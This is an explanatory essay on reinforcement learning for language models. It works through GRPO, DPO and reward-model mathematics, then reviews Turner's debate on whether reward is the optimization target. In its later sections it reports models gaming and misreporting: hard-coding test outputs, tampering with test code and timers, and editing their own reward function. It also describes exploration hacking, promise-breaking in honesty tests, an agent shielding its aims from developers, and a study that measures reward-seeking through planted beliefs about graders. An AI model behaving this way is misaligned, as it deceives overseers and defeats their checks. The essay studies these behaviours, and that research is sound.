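Lambert's descriptions of the intended reader vary. In the Interconnects post, Lambert calls the book "not a beginner book" and recommends it to people with a bachelor's degree in computer science, but also describes it as the simplest way to start from roughly no knowledge of RL for language models. The online introduction is for readers with entry-level experience in RL, and the lectures are for early graduate students. In all three cases, readers should already know how to program and how neural networks learn.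 For more RL, Lambert still refers readers to Silver's lectures, Levine's Berkeley course and Sutton and Barto's textbook.

### From games to text

Lambert's *Lecture 3* uses the vocabulary of Markov decision processes to explain the two ways to describe a language model as an RL agent. The table compares both with CartPole.

| | CartPole | Text, one token at a time | Text, one answer at a time |
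|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Position and speed of cart and pole | The prompt | The prompt |
| Action | Push left or right | The next token | The whole answer |
| Next state | Depends on physics | The old text plus the new token | None, because the episode ends |
| Reward | 1 for each step | One score after the last token | One score |
| Usual discount γ | Below 1 | 1 | Not needed |

PPO with a critic uses the token view, since the critic estimates a value after every token. GRPO mostly uses the answer view. It calculates one advantage for the whole answer and applies it to every token. If a model makes an arithmetic slip, corrects it and gets the right result, the update reinforces the slip along with the correction. This partly averages out over many answers, because answers with slips are wrong more often.

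The environment has no dynamics to learn, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. Apart from noise in the grader, all the randomness in the return comes from sampling the model's tokens. Developers can also restart from any point as often as they like, whereas a robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a cup. GRPO relies on these restarts to sample several answers to the same prompt.

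Discounting would be harmful when training language models. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would be multiplied by about 0.00004 at the first token, even though the first sentence may have set up the whole solution. Lambert points out that the score applies to the complete answer, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less credit.

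The biggest difference between reinforcement learning on a language model and on a simple task like CartPole is the starting policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens, so a policy that chose tokens at random would almost never write a sentence, let alone a proof. A pretrained model already writes coherent text, which leaves reinforcement learning much less to explore. RLHF also penalizes drift from the starting model to preserve what it learned in pretraining, which isn't a concern in CartPole because the policy starts untrained.

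Tools bring back the multi-step problem. A model repairing a program runs the tests, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again. It can't work out the error message just by adding tokens, and deleting the wrong file on the third step changes every later state. Long reasoning alone doesn't bring the problem back, because the model writes all of it, but a conversation does if the user's replies depend on what the model wrote.

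Agents like this face several problems covered in the older courses. The environment can be random, for instance when a website fails to load. The reward may depend on one decision out of thirty, and an algorithm that gives every token the same advantage doesn't credit that decision more than the others. Lambert also expects discounting to become relevant again. A discount of 0.95 per tool call would make success after 20 calls worth 0.36, giving the agent a reason to finish sooner. The program also has to distinguish the model's actions from the tool's output, which developers normally leave out of the update, as they do the prompt, because the model didn't choose those tokens.

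### The loss for a reward model

In RLHF, a reward model has to turn comparisons into scores. The usual method comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which gives each item a hidden strength. If the two answers to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training should make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, so the loss for one comparison is the negative log of that probability:

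loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The last column of the table gives the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores. This size determines how strongly one example pushes the scores apart.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the person's choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

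A comparison changes the model more the worse the model predicted it, and hardly at all if the model predicted it well, so a mislabeled comparison pushes the model hard in the wrong direction. Lambert writes that developers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs a single number, and usually train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

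Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the scores have no fixed zero. If we added 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt and left the other prompts alone, the loss wouldn't change. A score of 3 on a cooking question and 5 on a legal one therefore doesn't mean that the legal answer is better. RL algorithms that compare answers to the same prompt avoid this problem, because subtracting the group's average score removes any constant the reward model learned for that prompt.

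A single score also can't represent every pattern of preferences. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 88% prefer A to C. But people's preferences sometimes go in a circle, especially when the answers differ in several ways, such as accuracy, warmth and length. If 73% instead prefer C to A, and the data has equal numbers of each comparison, the reward model can do no better than give all three answers the same score and predict 50% every time. Lambert's lecture on preferences lists this problem along with two others, that preferences drift over time and that they depend on how someone frames the question.

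For mathematics, some developers use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning. Such a model could score the slip in the earlier example differently from the correction, but someone has to label the steps.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

With a reward model r, the penalized objective from control as inference becomes, for each prompt x:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

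Here y is the answer, and π_ref is still the starting model. The best policy has the same form as before:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

We can also prove this directly. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from π. Taking the log of the formula for π* and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this for the reward in J, the terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is:

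J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

In the earlier example, the starting model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and B gets a reward 1 point higher. With β = 1 and a reward of 0 for A, the unchanged model has J = 0.2. Always answering B gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.61, so J = −0.61. The best policy answers B about 40% of the time and reaches J = 0.30.

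The rearranged formula is useful for another reason. It expresses the reward through the probabilities of two policies, so we can put it into the reward model's loss. That loss uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the log Z(x) terms cancel. This matters because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can calculate. The result is the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

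loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. At β = 1, the model then implies odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that people prefer the chosen answer. At β = 0.1 it implies only 53%, so the loss stays higher and training moves the model much further from where it began. Lambert estimates in the opening lecture that DPO gets at least 80% of the final performance for much less work. RL usually performs better in the end, though Lambert calls the evidence mixed.

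Readers of RL code for language models may confuse two different "old" policies. The ratio in PPO and GRPO compares the current model with the version that generated the latest batch of answers, which changes with every batch. The penalty compares it with the starting model, which usually stays frozen for the whole run. According to Lambert, many RLVR programs drop the penalty because a checker leaves less to exploit than a reward model does. How far this holds depends on the quality of the checker.

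### GRPO by hand

GRPO first appeared in DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantages are:

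Right answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

Wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Each token in a right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. After this step, GRPO works like PPO, with the same ratio and clip, but it usually subtracts the KL penalty separately instead of including it in the reward.

A learner who checks these numbers against Lambert's code will get +1.62 and −0.54, because PyTorch by default divides by 7 instead of 8 when it calculates the variance. The difference is harmless, but a beginner could spend an afternoon finding the cause.

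The advantages change with the number of right answers:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. These groups take as much computation to train the model on as any other, but add nothing to its training apart from any KL penalty.

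How often all eight answers agree depends on the difficulty of the problem. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, they all agree less than 1% of the time. At 90% or 10% they agree 43% of the time, and at 99% or 1% they agree 92% of the time. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and developers have to keep finding problems of medium difficulty.

### Criticisms and variants

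Researchers have proposed many changes to GRPO since 2025. These four are among the best known:

| Variant | Problem with GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Favors very easy and very hard problems, and treats long answers differently from short ones | Doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and divides by a fixed length |
| DAPO | Wastes computing on groups that agree, and holds back rare tokens | Replaces those groups with new ones, and raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 |
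| GSPO | The ratios of single tokens can be erratic | Uses one ratio for the whole answer |
| CISPO | Clipping removes some tokens from the update | Caps each token's weight but keeps the token |

The criticism about difficulty follows from the formula. Without division by the standard deviation, the right answers in a group with one success out of eight have a total advantage of 0.875, compared with 2 in a group with four successes. Division raises the totals to 2.65 and 4, so the problem with one success counts for relatively more. Lambert isn't sure this is a fault, because a problem that the model has just solved for the first time may be the most valuable one in the batch. The objection seems stronger with a reward model. If the scores of eight equally good answers differ only by noise of 0.01, the division enlarges that noise until it looks like a real difference.

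Standard GRPO also has a length bias, because it averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token gets −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. Dividing every answer by the same fixed length makes the penalty per token equal. DAPO gets a similar result by dividing by the number of tokens in the batch.

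GSPO takes the geometric mean of the ratios of all the tokens in an answer. If one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes twice as likely and the others stay the same, the answer's ratio is about 1.0007, which is outside GSPO's usual range of 0.9997 to 1.0004. If the answer had a positive advantage, GSPO would stop reinforcing the whole answer, while GRPO would stop reinforcing only that token. GSPO and CISPO came from teams training very large models with unstable ratios, and Lambert suggests that small academic experiments may benefit less from them.

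A learner may also find that the clip has no effect. Many teams make only one update on each batch, when every ratio is still 1, so PPO and GRPO both become an ordinary policy gradient. But DAPO used 16 updates per batch. Tülu 3 used four for its smaller models but only one for its largest, to keep training stable.

Much of the work in 2026 deals with the mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them. *Score centering*, from September 2026, corrects a bias that older textbook writers had little reason to discuss. Suppose the training program gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, but the generating program gives them 60% and 40%. Both lead to an advantage of +1, so neither is better. Each A in the data pushes A's logit up by 0.5, and each B pushes it down by 0.5. On average, A's logit gains 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, only because the generating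 program chose A more often. Score centering subtracts this 0.1.

Subtracting the group average doesn't remove this bias. GRPO's advantages add up to zero over a group, but not over the answers in it that share a beginning. If a promising first step usually leads to success, most answers that continue from it have positive advantages, and the bias comes back. Lambert reports that many leading labs have quietly said they use score centering.

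Every variant in the table raises the log-probability of tokens in proportion to an advantage. Instead of memorizing the variants, a reader can ask how a new method calculates the advantage, how it limits the update and how it averages over tokens. Most papers change only one or two of these.

### Four other primers

Ernest Ryu's 2025 UCLA course, *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models*, is a better fit than Lambert's book for someone who wants to learn the mathematics in order. Ryu teaches deep RL first, then language models, and then combines them. This takes longer, but students learn about value functions before they need them.

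Stanford's CS336, *Language Modeling from Scratch*, has the best programming exercise. In the last assignment of the 2025 version, students measured how well a small Qwen mathematics model solved problems, trained it on worked solutions, and then implemented GRPO themselves. They also compared ways of normalizing the advantages and averaging over tokens, which let them see the effects of Dr. GRPO's changes. The assignment's unit tests catch many of the silent bugs that delayed Rahtz by months. Because the model is from the Qwen family, the exercise needs an additional random-reward run as a control.

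Sebastian Raschka's *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)* is gentler. Raschka uses a Qwen3 model small enough to run on modest hardware and spends several chapters on evaluation and on getting better answers without further training before introducing GRPO. The book is a good starting point for readers who are unsure how a language model generates text.

Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, which first appeared in December 2024, covers the widest range of RL. It has chapters on value-based, policy-based and model-based methods, and on language models. It is dense and works better as a reference than as a first book.

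### Can a learner start here?

The first exercise in Lambert's code is a reasonable test. The learner trains Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to spell words backward, a task where mistakes are easy to see. Lambert recommends first checking whether each group of answers contains both successes and failures. The learner then compares GRPO with two simpler methods, REINFORCE and RLOO. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group.

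For the group with two successes in eight, RLOO's baseline for a right answer is 1/7, so the advantage is 0.86. For a wrong answer, the baseline is 2/7 and the advantage is −0.29. These advantages are exactly 8/7 of Dr. GRPO's, so the two methods differ only by a constant factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. A learner who has worked this out on paper will understand why the two runs look similar.

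The exercise also rewards answers in the correct format. Suppose a correctly formatted answer earns an extra 0.1, and the model gets a hard word wrong eight times but formats three of the answers correctly. Those three answers then have an advantage of +1.29. If the bonus were 0.5 or 0.001, the advantage would still be about +1.29, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A small bonus therefore has about the same effect as a large one in groups where only the format varies. A learner who lowered the bonus and saw no change might suspect a bug.

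To understand these results, a reader needs to know about expected reward, baselines and the policy gradient, all of which Lambert derives, but not Q-learning, Bellman equations or critics. A learner who can program and train a neural network can therefore start with Lambert's book. UCLA ECE RLHF Reading Group's *Week 3 — Feb 26* covers the chapters on instruction tuning and reward models in one session, and its first learning objective is to write RLHF as a contextual bandit with a learned reward. Section 2.9 of Sutton and Barto would help with that objective, and Part 3 of Spinning Up gives a slower derivation of the policy gradient.

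To check whether they are ready to run the exercise, readers can try to predict what happens to GRPO when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, is almost zero. All eight answers would be nearly identical, so they would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing.

Lambert's primer works less well as a starting point for someone whose first project involves agents. It defines the value function in a few lines and explains generalized advantage estimation quickly, under auxiliary topics. That is enough to read the code, but probably not to work out why a critic gives bad estimates halfway through a task with 30 tool calls.

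### What these primers treat thinly

Exploration gets the least attention relative to its importance. In Lambert's exercises, it is controlled only by the sampling temperature and the number of answers per prompt, whereas Silver spends a whole lecture on ways to seek out uncertain actions. Readers need that older material to study whether RL can teach a model a strategy it almost never tries, or to study *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviors during training so that RL can't reinforce them.

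Rare behavior matters for safety even without any such strategy. If a model exploits a flaw in the grader once in 10,000 answers, a run with 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each would include about eight exploits. If the other seven answers in a group fail, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest in the table above. The learner therefore has to think about what a model will try over a whole run, and a few sample answers are a poor guide to that.

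These primers also leave a gap in value learning. GRPO avoids critics, so readers who learn only GRPO may never train one. But the research on interruptions depends on how an algorithm updates its value estimates, and Byrnes's objection to experience-based agents is about what a critic predicts for a plan the agent has never tried. More practically, a good critic could help find the decision that caused a failure in a long agent task, because its value estimate should fall right after that decision.

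Planning with a learned model of the environment hardly comes up in RLHF, where the next state is just the old text plus a token. It matters more for agents that have to predict what a website, a program or a person will do next. A researcher might ask whether a model's written reasoning compares the consequences of different actions, or settles on one action and then justifies it. Silver's eighth lecture and Murphy's chapters on model-based RL give the clear idea of planning needed to test this. The researcher could then change a predicted consequence in the middle of the reasoning and see whether the model chooses a different action.

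## Does "agents maximize reward" mislead learners?

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines RL as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and most later courses define it similarly. When someone asked on a forum in 2023 for the "least-problematic" resource for learning RL, one participant criticized the book's wording for implying that a trained agent's goal is to get reward. Another disagreed with the criticism, replying that this is exactly the agent's goal.

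People in this argument often mean different things by the same sentence:

- As a definition, it states which policy solves the problem, namely the one with the highest expected return.
- As a description of training, it states that the algorithm keeps changing the policy in ways that raise the return.
- As a claim about motives, it states that the trained system itself represents reward and picks actions in order to get it.

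A definition can't be false, and the description of training is roughly right, since policy-gradient methods follow an estimate of how the expected return changes. But the claim about motives doesn't follow from either. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) discusses a well-known example from the game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Training had raised the agent's return, but the agent hadn't learned to pursue the coin, let alone the reward for reaching it.

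### The reward hypothesis

Sutton and Barto also propose the broader *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. The hypothesis is about which goals people can write down as rewards, so it doesn't depend on what happens inside a trained network.

Some simple goals don't fit it easily. Suppose a website should show each of two job advertisements to half its visitors. If it shows the first with probability p, and the advertisements earn rewards of a and b, the expected reward is:

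p × a + (1 − p) × b

This is a straight line in p, so the best policy always shows the first advertisement if a is larger and never shows it if b is larger. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good, so no choice of rewards makes an even split the only best policy. A designer can get around this by adding a count of past views to the state and rewarding a balanced count, so a defender of the hypothesis could say that the original state left something out. The penalty in RLHF also goes beyond a plain sum of rewards, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the answer.

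### Turner's argument

The best-known criticism of the claim about motives came in July 2022 from Alex Turner, who had reviewed the textbook four years earlier. Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of trained agents, and admitted to having believed otherwise even after a PhD on RL theory. The argument covered only policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which Turner made clearer in a 2023 edit.

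Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A person who was a reward optimizer would rather have the brain's reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

The argument starts with how policy gradient methods use reward. The policy takes only the state as input. The training program uses the reward afterward to change the weights, without having to give it to the network. In the two-action example from Spinning Up, an update produces two new logits and doesn't store the reward.

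The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. If the network was recognizing trash and steering toward the can, the update strengthens those abilities. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if the robot had such thoughts and they contributed to the action. Turner adds that if the training room happened to have blue walls, nobody would expect the robot to start working for the sake of them.

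That comparison is convincing for one room but weaker for a varied training program, because the wall color changes while the link between good work and reward stays the same. Turner conceded that a broad set of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward more consistently than it strengthens any one skill.

Textbooks do contain proofs that some algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that these proofs assume agents explore far more than any real agent does. *Value iteration*, for example, passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent using this algorithm would eventually set off to get it. But an agent that has never tried the drug, and whose algorithm doesn't force it to, has no reward from the drug to pass back to earlier states.

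This protects us less the longer training runs. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of pressing its own reward button. After 10,000 episodes, there is about a 1% chance that it has pressed the button at least once. After 10 million, it almost certainly has, and the resulting update will have made another press more likely. Turner advised keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

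Another common argument is that training selects agents with high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people pursue other things.

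A robot that can plan and already cares about putting trash away would foresee that pressing the button might make it care about buttons instead, so it would leave the button alone. But an agent that protects its current aims from the button may also protect them from its developers.

Turner also denied that a reward function describes what its designers value. It is more like a training schedule. For example, the lunar lander in Hugging Face's course earns points for each leg on the ground because those points help the agent learn to land, not because anyone values leg contact for its own sake.

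The essay started a long argument. *Reward Functions*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists it with 128 comments, and a post titled "Reward IS the Optimization Target" followed about two months later.

### A hundred dogs and no biscuits

Ringer had misunderstood RL in the way Turner described, and set out to explain Turner's main point more simply. Ringer thinks the common comparison of RL to training a dog with biscuits is wrong, because the dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting earns them, whereas a model never receives anything. The model takes actions, then a separate program scores them and changes the model's parameters. In Ringer's alternative analogy, a breeder asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command, although none of them has ever had a biscuit.

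One reader objected that the dog-breeding analogy describes a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and changes them at random. A breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, but gradient descent uses that kind of information. The reader suggested instead imagining a trainer who monitors one dog's brain, modifies it to make sitting more likely, erases the dog's memory and tries again.

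The objection is right about half of the calculation. A policy-gradient program can compute how each weight affects the probability of each action, but not how an action leads to a reward. So the trainer in the analogy can read the dog's brain very well but has to experiment to find out which behavior the judges like.

Ringer then used the breeding picture to rewrite the common argument that models become deceptive because they learn that fooling people gets them more reward. Ringer split this into two claims. First, people may give high scores to behavior they would reject if they knew more, and training then makes that behavior more common, whatever the model's aims. Second, training might produce a model with its own goal that closely tracks people's scores, and such a model might deceive people to serve that goal.

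Ringer went too far in one place, by treating it as obvious that a model can't learn the goal "get more reward" because it never sees the reward. A commenter pointed out that a designer can feed the reward to the agent as an input. Even without that input, language models can work out a lot about how developers grade them, since their training data includes text about RL and they often see the test results for their own code.

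### Agents that do maximize an estimate of reward

The participant who defended the textbook in 2023 pointed out that it opens with bandits. A simple bandit algorithm keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are 0.4 for action A and 0.6 for action B, so the agent picks B. If we change the stored estimate for A to 0.7, the agent will switch to A on its next turn without further training.

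Q-learning passes the same test because it stores an estimated return for each action. An agent that plans with a model of its environment and its rewards also passes, since editing the reward model immediately changes which plan ranks highest. PPO's policy fails the test. PPO has a critic, but the critic affects the policy only through training updates, so editing its estimates wouldn't change what a trained agent does.

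Even an agent that plans with a learned reward model is maximizing an estimate of reward. If the model had learned that the right-hand end of the level is valuable, the agent would run right wherever the coin was, as the CoinRun agent did. Critics of Turner also cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which searches through possible moves. Turner replied that searching with an evaluation learned from past results doesn't show that the whole system has the training signal as its goal.

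The two sides in the 2023 thread each thought the other's claim applied only in narrow circumstances. The textbook's defender thought Turner's argument didn't apply to most current AI. Another participant answered that the textbook's guarantees hold only for an agent that compares every action in every state, which real agents can't do. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different algorithms in mind. The textbook's wording best fits its early chapters, where agents choose by comparing stored values. It is most likely to mislead in chapter 13, on policy gradients, the chapter that readers interested in language models need most.

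A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a later post on existential risk from AI, suggested that RL without planning "maximizes reward" in the sense that pretraining minimizes the error in predicting text. A pretrained model predicts well because of learned habits, without having to reason about its error.

Turner and Ringer both say the wording confused them, but other researchers replied that fewer people made the mistake than Turner supposed. Nobody seems to have tested the wording on students, so it is hard to know how many learners it confuses.

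### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the target after all. Turner replied in a second essay on December 19, 2025, that nearly all the cases were specification gaming, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of tests. The 2022 essay had been about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, and Turner thought the phrase "reward hacking" had led people to confuse this with specification gaming.

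Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, that an agent would form other aims first because it would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about reward before RL begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what will score well, and that reasoning raises its reward, RL can strengthen it. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022. Models may also have learned from text that describes clever AIs as chasing reward, and come to behave like those AIs. Turner also expects that developers could deliberately produce a reward optimizer fairly easily, perhaps just by telling a model to act like one.

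Turner still maintained that it isn't true by definition that agents pursue reward, that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and that RL-trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal. For the last claim, Turner cited Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Claude edited its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence against frequent tampering but weaker evidence about motives, since a model could pursue a high score without thinking to edit the reward function.

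Two predictions make the position testable. Turner expects that nobody will publish a result in which an RL-trained system meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the completed task over the completed task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings.
- The behavior comes from standard RL, and not from instructions or examples that teach the model to maximize reward.
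- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by editing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction is that even if someone publishes such a result, nobody will show that RL alone caused the behavior. Suitable evidence would be the same behavior in a model that was never trained on text about AI, or in one from which researchers had removed stereotypes of badly behaved AI.

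Some readers doubted that the distinction matters in practice. One argued that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, seems to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to its reward than to what people intended, since it will tamper with test code. Another described a model that was told to speed up a program and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is only an input to that function, like a camera pointed at the task. The difference between the two is clearest when an agent can access the reward value that training uses, which language models rarely can.

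### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner also wrote that nobody knew a reliable way to test why a model took an action, since different motives can produce the same behavior. Seven months later, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a partial solution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor watching the model. They cite Turner's point that a model can score well without any idea of reward, and they don't count such a model as reward-seeking.

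Their method resembles editing the bandit's stored numbers. If a model follows its beliefs about the grader, changing those beliefs should change its behavior. The obvious way to change them is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes works. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of o3 from late in training answered 4. But models often recognize such a prompt as a trick. One reasoned that it should side with the user because the real graders would want that, so it was still seeking reward even though its behavior looked good.

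Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through training. They wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds, including one in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to ordinary loops. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They then trained the model they were studying on these documents, as in pretraining. The documents described only what the grader liked and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't simply copy the behavior.

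One belief on its own isn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them to please users. To rule this out, the documents also gave another party the opposite preference. This party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. The researchers trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped, and measured:

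Grader gap = (rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that sides with the other party has a negative gap.

They first tested the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and the users was 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the model had favored the grader at the start. The method might also exaggerate the grader's influence, so changes in the gap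 are more reliable than its absolute size.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an OpenAI training run in the o3 line that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies to cover six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and both directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader grew during RL, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

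A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
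|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the coding results, Højmark and colleagues compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader rewards finishing as when it believed the opposite. The late checkpoint's odds were about 68 times as high.

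The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make an honest model dishonest. The opposite documents caused the big change, making a model that usually broke its promise keep it. Højmark and colleagues see this as a warning that a model may behave honestly only because it believes graders reward honesty.

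They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with RL to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average grader gap of gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 points, but raised that of Kimi K2.5, another open model, only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi K2.5 took to cheating less readily.

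### Does this meet Turner's conditions?

The late checkpoint comes closest to Turner's first condition in the column where it broke its promise 9% of the time. In the other 91% of runs, it normally left the task unfinished because it believed the grader wanted that, even though it had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. This looks like choosing reward over the task, and the rate is well above 70%. But the model could also have stopped to keep its promise, and the documents made honesty more prominent for every copy. The result held on a second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, but two tests of honesty are still far from the varied settings Turner asked for.

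The o3 checkpoints seem to meet the condition about standard RL, although the extra training on documents makes this a little less clear. They clearly don't meet the remaining condition, because using single quotes or breaking a promise doesn't interfere with the reward signal. This evidence therefore doesn't refute Turner's first prediction or the second, which depends on it.

The study undermines a stronger view that readers might take from Turner and Ringer, that RL only builds habits and beliefs about reward play no part. Late in RL, this model's honesty depended heavily on a belief about reward. The documents didn't give the model any reward, so a model can act on ideas about a grader whose scores it never sees.

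The study can't determine whether the model values approval for its own sake. A model that wanted to avoid modification might try just as hard to please its graders, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. They also note that the trend comes from a single RL run, that most of the tasks were short, and that they had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. A gap of zero on a new model might therefore only mean that the documents had failed.

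Each rate in the honesty table comes from about 300 attempts, but those attempts don't show how much the rates would vary between training seeds. The test with falsified reports doesn't either, because it used the same trained copies.

Readers of the forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, raised other doubts. One asked whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to distrust fake documents. The researchers agreed that the lack of such training helps, and expect that more capable models might recognize the documents as fake. Another reader suggested that pretraining supplies the concept of a test and RL strengthens that concept whenever it helps, which is the mechanism Turner accepted in 2025. The same reader quoted Anthropic's tests on its own recent models, in which suppressing internal signs of grader awareness mostly changed superficial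 aspects of style.

A model can also cheat a lot without becoming a general reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by Højmark and colleagues for OpenAI's blog, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and does so without thinking about grading. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes models much closer to this, which had learned a wide range of tricks through RL and had only a slight drive to prefer them to honest attempts. This description fits Kimi K2.5 better than gpt-oss-120b, so the effect of training on flawed tests probably varies between models.

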